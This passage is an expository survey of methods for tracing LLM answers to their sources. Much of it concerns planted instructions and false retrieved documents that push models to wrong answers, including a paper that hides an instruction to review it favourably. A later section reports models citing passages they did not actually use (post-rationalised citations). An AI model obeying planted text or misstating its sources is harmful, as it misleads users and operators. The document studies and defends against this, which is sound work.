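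In the water report example, the model might give substantial probability to both 2019 and 2017. Suppose each year takes two tokens, "20" followed by "19" or "17". The model computes the attention weights for both steps before the software picks the last token, so AT2 would give every passage the same score whichever year the model stated. Removing a passage can distinguish the two answers because it changes the probability of each year by a different amount.

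## Tests with planted passages, where the source is known

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained and evaluated AT2 on removal effects, so its scores cannot show whether removal picks out the right passages. Planting the source gives a separate check. Suppose someone adds five statements to the water report, each saying that the reservoir closed in 2015, a year that appears nowhere else in the report. If the model then answers "2015", the answer almost certainly came from those statements, and a good attribution method should find them.

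Security researchers run such tests because attackers also plant text. Many applications give a model web pages, emails or search results that outsiders can edit, and text planted there can change the model's answers. The application's operator then has to find the text responsible.

### Planting a wrong answer

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, planted instructions in long documents and false documents in search results. The long documents were Wikipedia paragraphs (from the MuSiQue dataset), stories (NarrativeQA) and meeting transcripts (QMSum), with average lengths between 10,600 and 18,400 words. The researchers had GPT-3.5 make up a wrong answer to a question about each document. At five random places in the document, they inserted an instruction to give that answer, then cut the document into 100-word passages.

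For the tests with false texts, the researchers took questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. For each question, they added five false texts supporting the same wrong answer to a database of millions of texts. The model then read 50 texts retrieved from that database.

Each attribution method then returned its five highest-scoring passages. Precision is the share of these that were planted. Random choice would give a precision of about 0.1 on the false documents and 0.05 on the Wikipedia paragraphs. Recall is the share of the planted passages that the method found. For the instructions, recall is lower than precision because some instructions run across two passages, so there are about six passages to find and each method returns only five.

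The planted text is not quite certain to be the source. Llama-3.1-8B never gave the chosen wrong answers when no instructions were planted, but without the false documents it still gave them for 5% of the Natural Questions, 9% of the MS MARCO questions and 17% of the HotpotQA questions. With three false documents per question, it gave them for 68% of the HotpotQA questions, so up to a quarter of those wrong answers might have appeared anyway. Some may be accidental matches, since the researchers counted any output that contained the chosen answer.

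### TracLLM: removal with a narrowing search

TracLLM measures the effect of removing or adding text, but it starts with large blocks. To find five passages among 200, it does the following:

1. It halves the context repeatedly until there are eight groups of 25 passages.
2. It scores each group by its effect on the probability of the original answer.
3. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
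4. It splits each remaining group in two and returns to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

This takes six rounds with at most ten groups in each, so TracLLM scores fewer than 60 groups instead of 200 passages.

The scores in step 2 can be leave-one-out scores, single-passage scores or Shapley values. TracLLM runs the search with each and gives every passage the highest of its three scores, so a passage that matters only in combination with others can rank highly even though its single-passage score is near zero.

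Wang and colleagues also changed how they average Shapley values. Suppose an answer needs two passages, and adding the second raises the answer's probability by 0.8. Each passage comes before the other in about half of all random orders, where it adds nothing, so its ordinary average is 0.4. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions, which gives 0.8. On Natural Questions, this raised the precision of a Shapley-only version from 0.78 to 0.90. However, an irrelevant passage may also score higher if a few of its measurements are high by chance.

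TracLLM with exact Shapley values provably finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases, provided the search returns at least as many passages as are responsible. In the first case, any one of the passages is enough to produce the answer, and in the second, the model needs all of them. A real document can easily fall outside both cases. For example, if an answer depends on two facts and the document states each fact twice, no single passage is sufficient or necessary.

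### AttnTrace: attention over random subsets

The same group later built a faster method, *AttnTrace*, from attention weights (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). It starts from average attention, but takes the mean over a passage's tokens instead of the sum. The group found that most of the attention on a passage falls on a few tokens, often full stops, and suspect that models use these tokens to gather information from the whole sentence.

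A mean over every token can hide this pattern. Suppose five tokens of a 100-token planted passage each receive an attention weight of 0.01 and the other 95 each receive 0.0001. The mean is about 0.0006, the same as for an ordinary passage whose 100 tokens all receive 0.0006. AttnTrace averages only the five most-attended tokens, which gives 0.01 for the planted passage and 0.0006 for the ordinary one.

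The other change deals with passages that compete for attention. AttnTrace draws 30 random subsets of the context, each containing 40% of the passages. It places the original answer after each subset, runs the model and records the attention. If $e_b(t)$ is the average for the five most-attended tokens of passage $t$ in subset $b$, or zero if the subset leaves the passage out, the final score is

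$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} e_b(t)$$

where $B$ is the number of subsets. The formula adds a little noise, because a passage that happens to be in 15 subsets gets a higher score than an equally attended one in 10. Dividing by the number of subsets that contain the passage would avoid this.

AttnTrace and ContextCite both run the model on random parts of the context, but AttnTrace records where the model attends when given the answer and does not use the answer's probability.

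### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The table gives precision and the average time per answer for one dataset of each kind. ContextCite used 500 removals here, far more than in its own experiments, to bring its amount of computation close to TracLLM's.

| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | False documents (HotpotQA) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
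| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Single-passage scores | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| Self-citation | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Gradients | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |

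AttnTrace matched or beat every method in the table on all six datasets, and it was more than 15 times as fast as TracLLM on both datasets shown. It took about ten times as long as plain average attention because it runs the model 30 times, though those runs can be done in parallel on several GPUs.

With Qwen-2-7B, AttnTrace kept its lead on the false documents, with a precision of 0.99 on HotpotQA against 0.89 for TracLLM. On planted instructions, the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other. AttnTrace's higher accuracy on instructions may therefore not carry over to other models, although its time savings do.

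Single-passage scores came within 0.03 of TracLLM's precision on both datasets while using less than 2% of its computing time. They work well here because each planted text can produce the wrong answer by itself. When Wang and colleagues planted two texts that GPT-4o-mini had to combine, single-passage scores found only 14% of the planted instructions and 36% of the false documents, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. In a similar test, AttnTrace found 98% and 99%.

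RAGOrigin, the best of the faster alternatives to AttnTrace, also scores each text separately. It did at least as well as AttnTrace on all six standard datasets, with a precision of 0.97 on HotpotQA, and took less time. AttnTrace's advantage appeared when the researchers spread one instruction over several passages. Its precision was then between 0.78 and 0.84, while RAGOrigin's was about 0.33.

The precision of self-citation, in which a model is asked to name the passages behind its answer, depended heavily on the model and the kind of planted text. GPT-4o reached a precision of 0.88 on HotpotQA's false documents, higher than TracLLM's, and 0.74 on the planted instructions in MuSiQue. The small Qwen-2-7B reached 0.92 on HotpotQA but only 0.12 on MuSiQue. A false document reads like evidence for the answer, so a model looking for support will tend to cite it, while an instruction to give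 that answer offers no such evidence.

### Which explanations the researchers tested

AT2 beat average attention on planted instructions but did worse on false documents in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Average attention, Llama | AT2, Llama | Average attention, Qwen | AT2, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Instructions* | | | | |
| MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
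| QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| *False documents* | | | | |
| Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that AT2 performs poorly because the planted passages split the model's attention, and because the coefficients AT2 learns for each head do not suit every task. They did not test either explanation on AT2. Split attention is a poor explanation for the reversal, since it affects average attention too and both kinds of test used five planted texts. Unsuitable coefficients are a more plausible cause, and training AT2 on contexts with false documents and then retesting it would show whether this is right.

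The way the methods add up attention may also matter. In its original form, AT2 sums attention over a passage's tokens, which favours long passages, while the average-attention baseline here divides by the number of tokens. This difference matters little when every passage has 100 words, as in the instruction tests, but summing could rank a short false document below longer genuine ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because the gap almost disappears in Qwen-2-7B, which was tested on the same kind of documents.

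The researchers suspect that ContextCite, TracLLM and Shapley values are held back by relying on the probability of an answer, which is a noisy measure because it also depends on things like the length of the context. This explanation is also untested. Shapley values had low precision on MuSiQue partly because they were computed from only five random orders. Using 20 raised precision from 0.68 to 0.95, but took about half an hour per answer. On HotpotQA, going from ten orders to 20 raised precision only from 0.75 to 0.78.

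The researchers tested AttnTrace's components. On MuSiQue, averaging the top five to ten tokens of each passage worked best, and accuracy fell gradually with more tokens. Using random subsets of the context worked considerably better than using all of it. Both changes therefore help, but whether the subsets help for the reason the researchers give depends on how attention behaves when several passages support the same answer.

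### Attention dispersion

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so passages that attract its attention for the same reason have to share that total. Wang and colleagues call this attention dispersion. In the simplest case, $m$ tokens have identical keys. They have the same dot product with the query, so the softmax gives them equal weights of at most $1/m$. For five such tokens, the limit is 0.2 each.

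Real keys are similar at best. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scaled scores in the set, the largest weight in it satisfies

$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

When $\Delta = 0$, the limit is again $1/m$. For ten tokens, a gap of 2 raises it from 0.1 to 0.45, and a gap of 5 raises it to 0.94. Dispersion is therefore unavoidable only when the scores are close together.

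The published bound replaces $\Delta$ with a limit based on how much the keys vary:

$$\Delta \le \lVert q \rVert \sqrt{\frac{2m\,\lambda_{\max}}{d}}$$

Here $\lVert q \rVert$ is the Euclidean length of the query vector, $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the keys in the direction where they vary most. Because $m$ appears under the square root, the combined bound becomes weaker for large sets unless the keys also become more alike. If $\lVert q \rVert\sqrt{2\lambda_{\max}/d}$ stays at 1, for example, the limit is 0.80 for two tokens, 0.72 for ten and 0.96 for 50. The bound therefore supports dispersion for near-copies, but it does not show that adding more planted text always lowers the largest weight.

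Wang and colleagues planted false documents in HotpotQA contexts, each replacing an ordinary one so that the context stayed the same length. As they planted more, the average maximum attention weight on a planted token fell steadily. In one example with ten false documents, they also plotted the fifth-layer keys of each document's final token, and the keys of the false documents formed a cluster.

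Dispersion lowers the weight of each planted passage, but it makes the ranking wrong only when something irrelevant, such as an attention sink, receives a moderate amount of attention. If five planted passages share half of a head's attention equally, each gets 0.1. They still rank above an ordinary passage with 0.02 but fall below a title with 0.12.

Random subsets reduce the competition for attention among false documents. AttnTrace draws subsets of 20 from 50 texts, five of which are false documents. A subset that contains one particular false document contains an average of 1.6 of the other four, and about 13% of such subsets contain none of them. In that 13%, the limit on a relevant token's attention weight would rise from 0.2 to 1 in the identical-key case with one relevant token per document.

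Subsets could also improve accuracy by shortening the context or by averaging out chance differences between runs. The published comparisons of subset sizes used three and five planted instructions. Repeating them with a single instruction, which has no competing copies, would show how much of the benefit comes from causes other than dispersion.

Dispersion also affects ordinary documents that state a fact more than once. If pages 3 and 212 of the water report both give the year of the closure, each might get half the attention it would get alone. If half the usual weight is enough to stand out, attention handles this repetition better than leave-one-out, which scores both pages at zero.

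### From planted text to ordinary evidence

Leave-one-out misses duplicates, so its scores of 0.17 and 0.27 were almost inevitable in tests with five texts that serve the same purpose. These scores are weak evidence of how it performs when only one passage contains the answer.

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the test. Trinh and colleagues tested TracLLM and AttriBoT, the fast approximation of leave-one-out, on HotpotQA without planted text. Removing the top-ranked passage lowered the log-probability by 22.3 for TracLLM and 23.3 for AttriBoT in Llama-3-8B, and by 88.7 and 92.2 in Qwen3-8B. TracLLM no longer had its large advantage over leave-one-out. The measure favours leave-one-out, but ContextCite did much better than both methods in Llama-3-8B, with a drop of 41.7.

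TracLLM regained its lead when Trinh and colleagues judged passages by whether the model answered cybersecurity questions correctly. Their score combined how much accuracy the top passages recovered by themselves with how much the model lost without them. With Llama-3-8B and only the top passage, TracLLM scored 0.61, ContextCite 0.38 and AttriBoT 0.31. TracLLM scored highest in seven of nine combinations of model and number of passages. The comparison did not include AttnTrace.

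Precision on planted text also treats every planted passage as equally responsible for the answer. If a model takes its wrong answer from only one of five false documents, an attribution method still gets full credit for naming all five. The experimenter knows that the planted passages together changed the answer, but not how much each one contributed.

Removing the passages that a method names confirms that, as a group, they contain the cause. With three instructions planted in each MuSiQue document, Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong answer 77% of the time. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced this to 1%. With three false documents planted for Natural Questions, the rate fell from 49% to 4%, slightly below the 6% without planted text.

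Planted texts are also easier to find than most evidence because they usually state the wrong answer outright, so a text search would often be enough. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this on MuSiQue, ranking passages by how similar their meaning was to the answer's. This baseline ignores the answering model, yet its precision of 0.72 equalled ContextCite's. TracLLM reached 0.94, so the better methods do more than match text. But as with the altered passages in NQ-Swap, these tests provide little evidence about answers that the model has to work out.

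Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, gave models ten retrieved passages and altered one. When all the passages were genuine, the models spread their attention roughly equally, with slightly more on later passages. A planted passage received far more than its share wherever it appeared, typically because of phrases that stated or strongly implied the wrong answer. A rule that compared an altered set with a clean one, and picked the set with more uneven attention as the altered one, was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

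That pattern depends on the planted passage being in the minority. If most of the passages are planted, they share the attention and no longer stand out. If only one or two genuine passages contain the right answer, they may attract so much attention that a filter removes them as suspicious. This second problem suggests that rare genuine evidence can stand out too, which helps attribution, but it also means that high attention does not show whether a passage is honest. Choudhary and colleagues describe attention as a practical stand-in for influence and do not claim that it measures cause. Attackers can also try to mislead the tracing method. Such attempts have weakened self-citation and attention-based filters, though AttnTrace withstood those its developers tried.

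AttnTrace's high scores are weaker evidence about the model's original attention than they seem, because the method records attention in 30 altered contexts, most of which lack some of the planted passages. Plain average attention, computed from the full text, is a better measure of how well the original weights identify planted passages. Its precision on HotpotQA is 0.75, far above the 0.1 expected by chance, but about one in four of the passages it selects is an ordinary one.

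Planted-passage tests also usually present the context as one flat text. *Tokengeist* points out that in a long conversation, a method designed for flat text can identify the model's own summary of a document and miss the document itself.

### Using one model's attention to explain another's answer

Companies that sell access to closed models do not usually provide attention weights. *OmniTrace* (2026), which uses attention to trace answers to text, images, sound and video, lists this as a limitation and does not apply its method to such models. Wang and colleagues gave the context, the question and the closed model's answer to Llama-3.1-8B and used that model's attention instead.

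When GPT-5 gave wrong answers on MuSiQue, with three instructions planted in each document, the method found 92% of the planted passages. It found 93% when Llama-3.1-8B traced its own answers. Removing the five top-ranked passages reduced GPT-5's rate of wrong answers from 60% to zero. On Natural Questions, the method found 97% of the false documents, and the rate of wrong answers fell from 42% to 4%.

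Removing the passages showed that they caused GPT-5's answers. The attention came entirely from Llama, so it does not show where GPT-5 attended. Recall on MuSiQue was similar for all six closed models tested, between 0.87 and 0.92, as would be expected if Llama was simply finding the text that best matched the answer, whichever model had produced it.

The two models could easily rely on different passages. If GPT-5 reads the year of the closure on page 3 of the water report while Llama attends mainly to page 212, the borrowed weights will point to page 212. If GPT-5 learned the year in training and did not use the report, Llama would still attend to a page that gives the year. The planted tests largely avoid both problems, because the wrong answer appears only in the planted passage and the model is unlikely to have learned it.

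One model's attention can still help find suspicious text in another model's input. Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B to filter passages before GPT-4o read them, which reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 33.4% to 5.2% on a set of questions about recent news. In another case, GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting a research paper in which an author had hidden an instruction telling language models to review it favourably. AttnTrace, running on Llama, took 36 seconds to rank the passage with that instruction first among all the passages of the 18,350-word paper.

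One model's probabilities, like its attention, can be used to trace another model's answer to its source. Google's AI search summary advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because of a joke in a Reddit thread. TracLLM identified the joke among 303 comments using Llama's probabilities for Google's answer. A person who read the thread would have reached the same conclusion, since only a comment about glue could explain the advice.

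Removing passages can also test a closed model directly. Wang and colleagues ran TracLLM on GPT-4o-mini. They could not obtain the probability of its original answer, so they compared the wording of that answer with the wording of its new ones. The method found 90% of the planted passages on MuSiQue, and removing the five top-ranked passages cut the rate of wrong answers from 75% to zero.

Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, apply the same principle within passages. Their method records the exact text a model received, masks suspicious stretches of it and reruns the model to see whether the error persists. They argue that naming whole passages is too coarse, because a false claim may be only a few words long and the rest of the passage may be accurate. For the altered water report, deleting a whole planted passage could also delete the true account of the crack, while masking the words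 "closed in 2015" would keep that account.

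## Attention-based citations compared with labelled evidence

Researchers use planted passages to test attribution on text written to produce a known answer. For ordinary questions and documents, they have people or other models label the passages that support an answer, then check whether attention picks out the same ones. The labels identify passages that corroborate the answer, even if the model didn't use them to generate it.

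### Choosing heads by their attention to labelled evidence

The original retrieval score finds heads that copy a needle's words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead looked for heads that attend from the question to passages labelled as relevant. For head $h$, question $q$ and passage $d$, the score is

$$s_h(q,d) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\sum_{x \in d} a_h(t,x)$$

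where $a_h(t,x)$ is the head's attention weight on passage token $x$ when the model processes question token $t$. If a question has four tokens, and the head puts 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 of their attention on the passage, the score is 0.2.

The researchers chose heads by adding up each head's scores for the labelled passages and averaging the totals over a small set of questions. They used either 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, or 128 search questions from Natural Questions. The method needs labels for the relevant passages but not answers to the questions. Three separate samples of 128 questions produced similar lists, and any two lists shared 50 to 57 of their top 64 heads.

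They ranked new passages by averaging the scores of the top 16 heads, or 32 in a model with 70 billion parameters. They then subtracted the score each passage got when the question was just "N/A", which corrects for passages that attract attention whatever the user asks. The table shows how much of the labelled evidence in LongMemEval this method found with different sets of heads.

| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
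|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Copying heads | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| Query-focused heads | 85.6% | 83.2% |

The improvement over copying heads came partly from the new score and partly from using realistic questions. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new score to needle tests, the resulting heads found 83.4% of the evidence in Llama and 79.7% in Qwen. The score alone accounted for about half of the gain in Llama and most of it in Qwen.

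The query-focused heads are mostly different from the copying heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two top-32 lists shared only 8 heads, and the two top-64 lists shared 32. Masking the top 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though they had been selected using needle tests. This may be because the query-focused heads locate the needle and other heads can take over the copying, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

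### Ranking passages and answering from them

Zhang and colleagues also had models answer using only the highest-ranked passages from contexts of 90,000 to 120,000 tokens. This improved Llama-3.1-8B's results by more than 10% on both LongMemEval and CLIPPER, compared with reading the full context. On LongMemEval, the model's top ten passages contained 91.8% of the labelled evidence, compared with 79.2% for the better of two specialised search models. The heads also worked on questions that needed several facts, although they were identified using questions that needed only one.

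Finding the evidence did not always lead to a better answer. On LongMemEval, Llama-3.2-3B found 86.1% of the evidence, nearly as much as the 70-billion-parameter Llama (88.3%), but its accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 63.3% for the larger model. On CLIPPER, the five chapters it ranked highest contained 94.6% of the evidence, but it did no better with those chapters (24.4%) than with the whole book (25.2%).

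The researchers then tested the heads on BEIR, a collection of search tasks, by reordering 200 passages from a keyword search. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 38.4 for the keyword search, 48.5 for attention from all heads and 49.7 for the query-focused heads. Choosing heads seems to add little when the passages start in the keyword search's order, which is already useful. When the researchers shuffled the passages, the query-focused heads scored 47.5 and all heads scored 42.8. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a method that asks the model to write out rankings of small groups scored slightly higher than the query-focused heads (51.9 against 50.1), but it had to generate text more than 200 times per question.

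These results are about search. The method cannot attribute a particular answer because it uses attention from the question, which the model processes before it writes anything. A user who asked when the reservoir closed would get the same ranking of pages whether the model answered 2019 or 2017.

### Evidence that attention misses

Attributing a specific answer to its sources requires attention from the answer's own tokens. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested this kind of attention against labelled evidence in three ways: with all heads weighted equally, with query-focused heads, and with heads weighted by AT2's learned coefficients. It compared the results with models' own written citations and with two search methods that received both the question and the answer. In the main tests, each question came with about 20 documents, and citations were scored only where the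 model had answered correctly, so that models with wrong answers didn't lose points for failing to cite support that doesn't exist.

In one example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that the capital is Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The date appears only in the second document, but a reader needs both to check the answer.

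Attention was good at finding the document that contained the answer's words and worse at finding the documents that led to it. It also did worse on yes-or-no questions, where the answer's wording doesn't help locate the evidence. On these short answers, the better search method usually beat attention, probably because it could match words from the question.

Attention worked better on longer answers. In answers to questions about scientific papers and in summaries of government reports, the query-focused heads beat the models' own citations by at least 5 points on average in all six models tested. An automatic checker judged these citations by whether the top two passages supported each statement. Attention was less useful in Qwen models than in Llama models, and on short answers the two larger Qwen models did best with their own written citations. Combining attention, search and written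 citations gave the best average for every model, so the methods must miss partly different evidence.

Attention agreed less with the labels when the model's chain of reasoning was in the context, and hiding the reasoning tokens improved the scores. Buchmann and Gurevych describe attention as distracted by these tokens. The reasoning may instead be the immediate source of the answer. Because the labels cover only documents, a method that correctly cited the reasoning would score lower.

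### Tracing a statement through a conversation

The same difficulty arises when a model acts over many turns, because its latest statement may be based on something it wrote earlier. In an example from *Tokengeist*, an airline's AI agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent based that claim on its earlier decision that the customer was eligible, which combined the customer's health reason with a field in a booking record. Single-pass attribution gave its highest score to a cancellation confirmation that doesn't mention insurance.

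*Tokengeist* builds a chain of sources in these steps:

1. Score every earlier sentence by the attention it receives from the statement, and give each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. Select the three highest-scoring turns.
3. Stop at any turn that came from the user or the system instructions.
4. If a turn is the output of a tool, such as a database lookup, go to the message that called the tool.
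5. If the model wrote the turn, treat that whole turn as the statement and return to step 1, up to a depth of eight links.
6. At the end, drop any link that scores less than 85% as much as the strongest link from the same turn.

To test this, the researchers created reference links between turns in 685 recorded conversations. GPT-5.4 selected the statements to trace, and four GPT models separately listed and quoted the earlier turns each statement depended on. Three of the paper's authors reviewed GPT-5.4's links for 100 statements and accepted 95% of them. For most of the final 3,970 statements, the researchers chose a set of links that pointed to exactly the same turns as another model's set. One researcher settled 52 difficult or borderline cases by hand.

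The annotating models worked from the transcripts, and nobody removed a turn to see whether a later one changed. In the TauBench conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns, but the attention came from smaller open models. The scores therefore measure how well a method reconstructs where information appeared, and *Tokengeist* acknowledges that the links are not the model's internal causal graph.

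The next table compares average attention with ContextCite, both using the tracing steps above. The ranges cover four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. ConFETTI contains shorter conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and making medical appointments. Span F1 measures how many words the text a method locates shares with the labelled text, and link F1 measures whether the method connected the right turns.

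| Measure | Attention, ConFETTI | ContextCite, ConFETTI | Attention, TauBench | ContextCite, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span F1 | 45.7–48.2 | 40.0–40.6 | 34.0–36.4 | 27.5–33.3 |
| Original sources found (%) | 89.5–94.1 | 83.2–84.5 | 82.5–89.1 | 76.0–80.3 |
| Link F1 | 65.7–73.0 | 65.1–67.0 | 50.0–55.0 | 38.1–55.3 |

Attention located the labelled text better than ContextCite in every model, and it needed one model call per step instead of 64. Tracing a ConFETTI statement took about 0.6 seconds with attention and 23 seconds with ContextCite. The result was less clear for links between turns, where ContextCite did better in two of the four models on TauBench.

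ContextCite may also have had too few removals. A typical ConFETTI conversation had 77 sentences, so it was estimating 77 weights from 64 measurements. Scoring it against the labels may also count correct causal attributions as errors. If two turns state the same booking number and the model used only one, a method that finds that turn can still disagree with the reference links.

Much of the success in reaching original sources comes from the tracing procedure. Tracing still found 80.7% of the original sources in ConFETTI when a separate model that compares sentence meanings replaced attention. That method was much worse at connecting the right turns (link F1 37.4) and locating the text (span F1 30.0), so attention contributes more to those parts of the task.

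### Training models to write better citations

Most users see only the citations that a model writes, such as "[2]" after a sentence. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, argue that models treat these markers as generic symbols with little connection to the documents. Their method gives each document's marker a vector $c_i$, the average of the vectors for the document's tokens. When the model is about to cite something, a learned matrix converts its current internal vector into $z$, and the model chooses document $i$ with probability

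$$p_i = \frac{\exp(c_i \cdot z)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j \cdot z)}$$

The model therefore selects a citation by comparing what it is writing with the content of each document.

An extra training objective encourages later words of the answer to attend to markers already written, and to attend less to more distant ones. Because each marker now carries some of its document's content, this gives the model another way to use the document. On three question sets with Llama-3-8B, citation F1 averaged 53.2, compared with 50.3 for the best earlier method. Removing the attention objective lowered citation F1 by an average of 17%, but most of the drop came from one dataset, where it fell from 29.6 to 18.6. On the other two it fell by about 7%. Removing the document vectors lowered citation F1 by 26% on average.

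An automatic checker scored these citations by whether the cited documents supported the text, so the gains mean that the citations corroborate the text better. The trained attention is from the answer to its own citation markers, and it does not link a marker to the passage the model attended to when it produced the statement.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, bring causes into the training by rewarding citations according to removal effects. The model writes sentence numbers after each statement. If $r$ is the statement, $C$ the context and $E$ the cited sentences, the reward is

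$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The reward for a citation is the log probability of the statement given only the cited sentences, minus its log probability given the rest of the document. The first term is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement, and the second is low if the statement becomes unlikely without them. Suppose "The reservoir closed in 2019" has a probability of 0.80 given only a sentence on page 212 of a water report, and 0.05 given the rest of the report. Citing that sentence then gives a reward of log(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. Citing a sentence about staff pensions would give a negative reward, because the statement is much less likely given that sentence alone than given the rest of the report.

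Chuang and colleagues started with a Llama-3.1-8B model that other researchers had already trained to cite. They sampled ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised the citation F1 score from 73.8 to 77.5 on five long-document tasks. Training the model on 2,000 examples to prefer such citations gave 77.9 without the extra sampling and 79.1 with it. ContextCite with 256 removals scored 68.9, though with a version of Llama that lacked the citation training. Chuang and colleagues say a key reason for the gap is that ContextCite must estimate every sentence's importance from scratch, while their method, SelfCite, chooses among citations the model has already written.

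The model can raise its reward by citing more text, because this removes more from the second term's context. Chuang and colleagues counter this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations during training, so that the model can't improve just by citing more. Without this correction, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens, and the score on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5, below the untrained method's 64.1.

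GPT-4o judged the citations by whether they supported the statements, so the experiment shows that a model can learn from removal effects to find supporting text, but not whether the citations became better records of what the model used. The reward is also nearly the same for a good citation and an irrelevant one when the model can already produce the fact without the context.

### Correct citations for answers from memory

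Suppose the model learned the closure date in training and answers "2019" from memory. Its instructions require a source, so it finds a matching sentence and cites page 212. The citation is correct, since the page gives that year, but it is not faithful, because the page did not lead the model to the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. *ProvenAI* (2026) therefore scores a citation's match with labelled sources separately from the effect of removing a source.

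*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* tested for post-rationalisation by counting citations of documents that merely happened to contain the answer, such as the words "Emperor penguin". It conjectured that the behaviour is common, but the test is imperfect because a model could have read the answer in one of those documents. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with an added control and found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model they were trained from, and one was slightly worse.

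A more direct test is to change the evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. For example, they might change every 2019 in the water report to 1990. The model used the report if it then answers "1990" and relied on memory if it still answers "2019".

| Model | Claims from memory | Of those, claims with a citation |
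|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited sources for remembered claims about as often as for claims they took from the passages. A reader could catch the error in this experiment because the edited passages no longer contained the date the model gave. With the original passages, the same behaviour would produce a citation that passes any check against labelled evidence.

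The rates depend on the edit. The test counted 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims as coming from memory when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may process a passage but discard its date as implausible, which the test would count as answering from memory.

The test can also miss answers from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. As Brink and colleagues pointed out about similar tests, a model may still rely on memory when the passages agree with it, so remembered answers could be more common in ordinary use than in the table.

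Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect remembered claims without editing the passages. They measured each method by its AUC for distinguishing remembered claims from claims taken from the passages. A standard checker of whether a passage supports a claim scored between 0.45 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with its remembered answers. This would explain failure on unedited passages, but the edited passages here contradicted the remembered claims, so the checker also seems to be poor at noticing changed numbers.

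ContextCite did no better than guessing either, with an AUC of 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged an AUC of 0.79 across the six models. They mainly detect whether the model has memorized the fact, not whether it used that memory to make the claim. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce unaided, their AUC was only 0.65.

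Abbas and colleagues did not test attention, which might do better. Kahardipraja and colleagues could usually tell from a model's retrieval heads whether a word came from the passage or from memory, but only for passages that contradicted what the model knew. Any test of attention would need to measure it at the right point in the answer. Abbas and colleagues cite work by van Dort and Heuss on a model with 8 billion parameters, which used simple heuristics to choose citations in parallel with producing the answer. Attention at the marker "[2]" may therefore show how the model picked a document to cite. To find where it got the year "2019", it is better to look at attention at the year itself.
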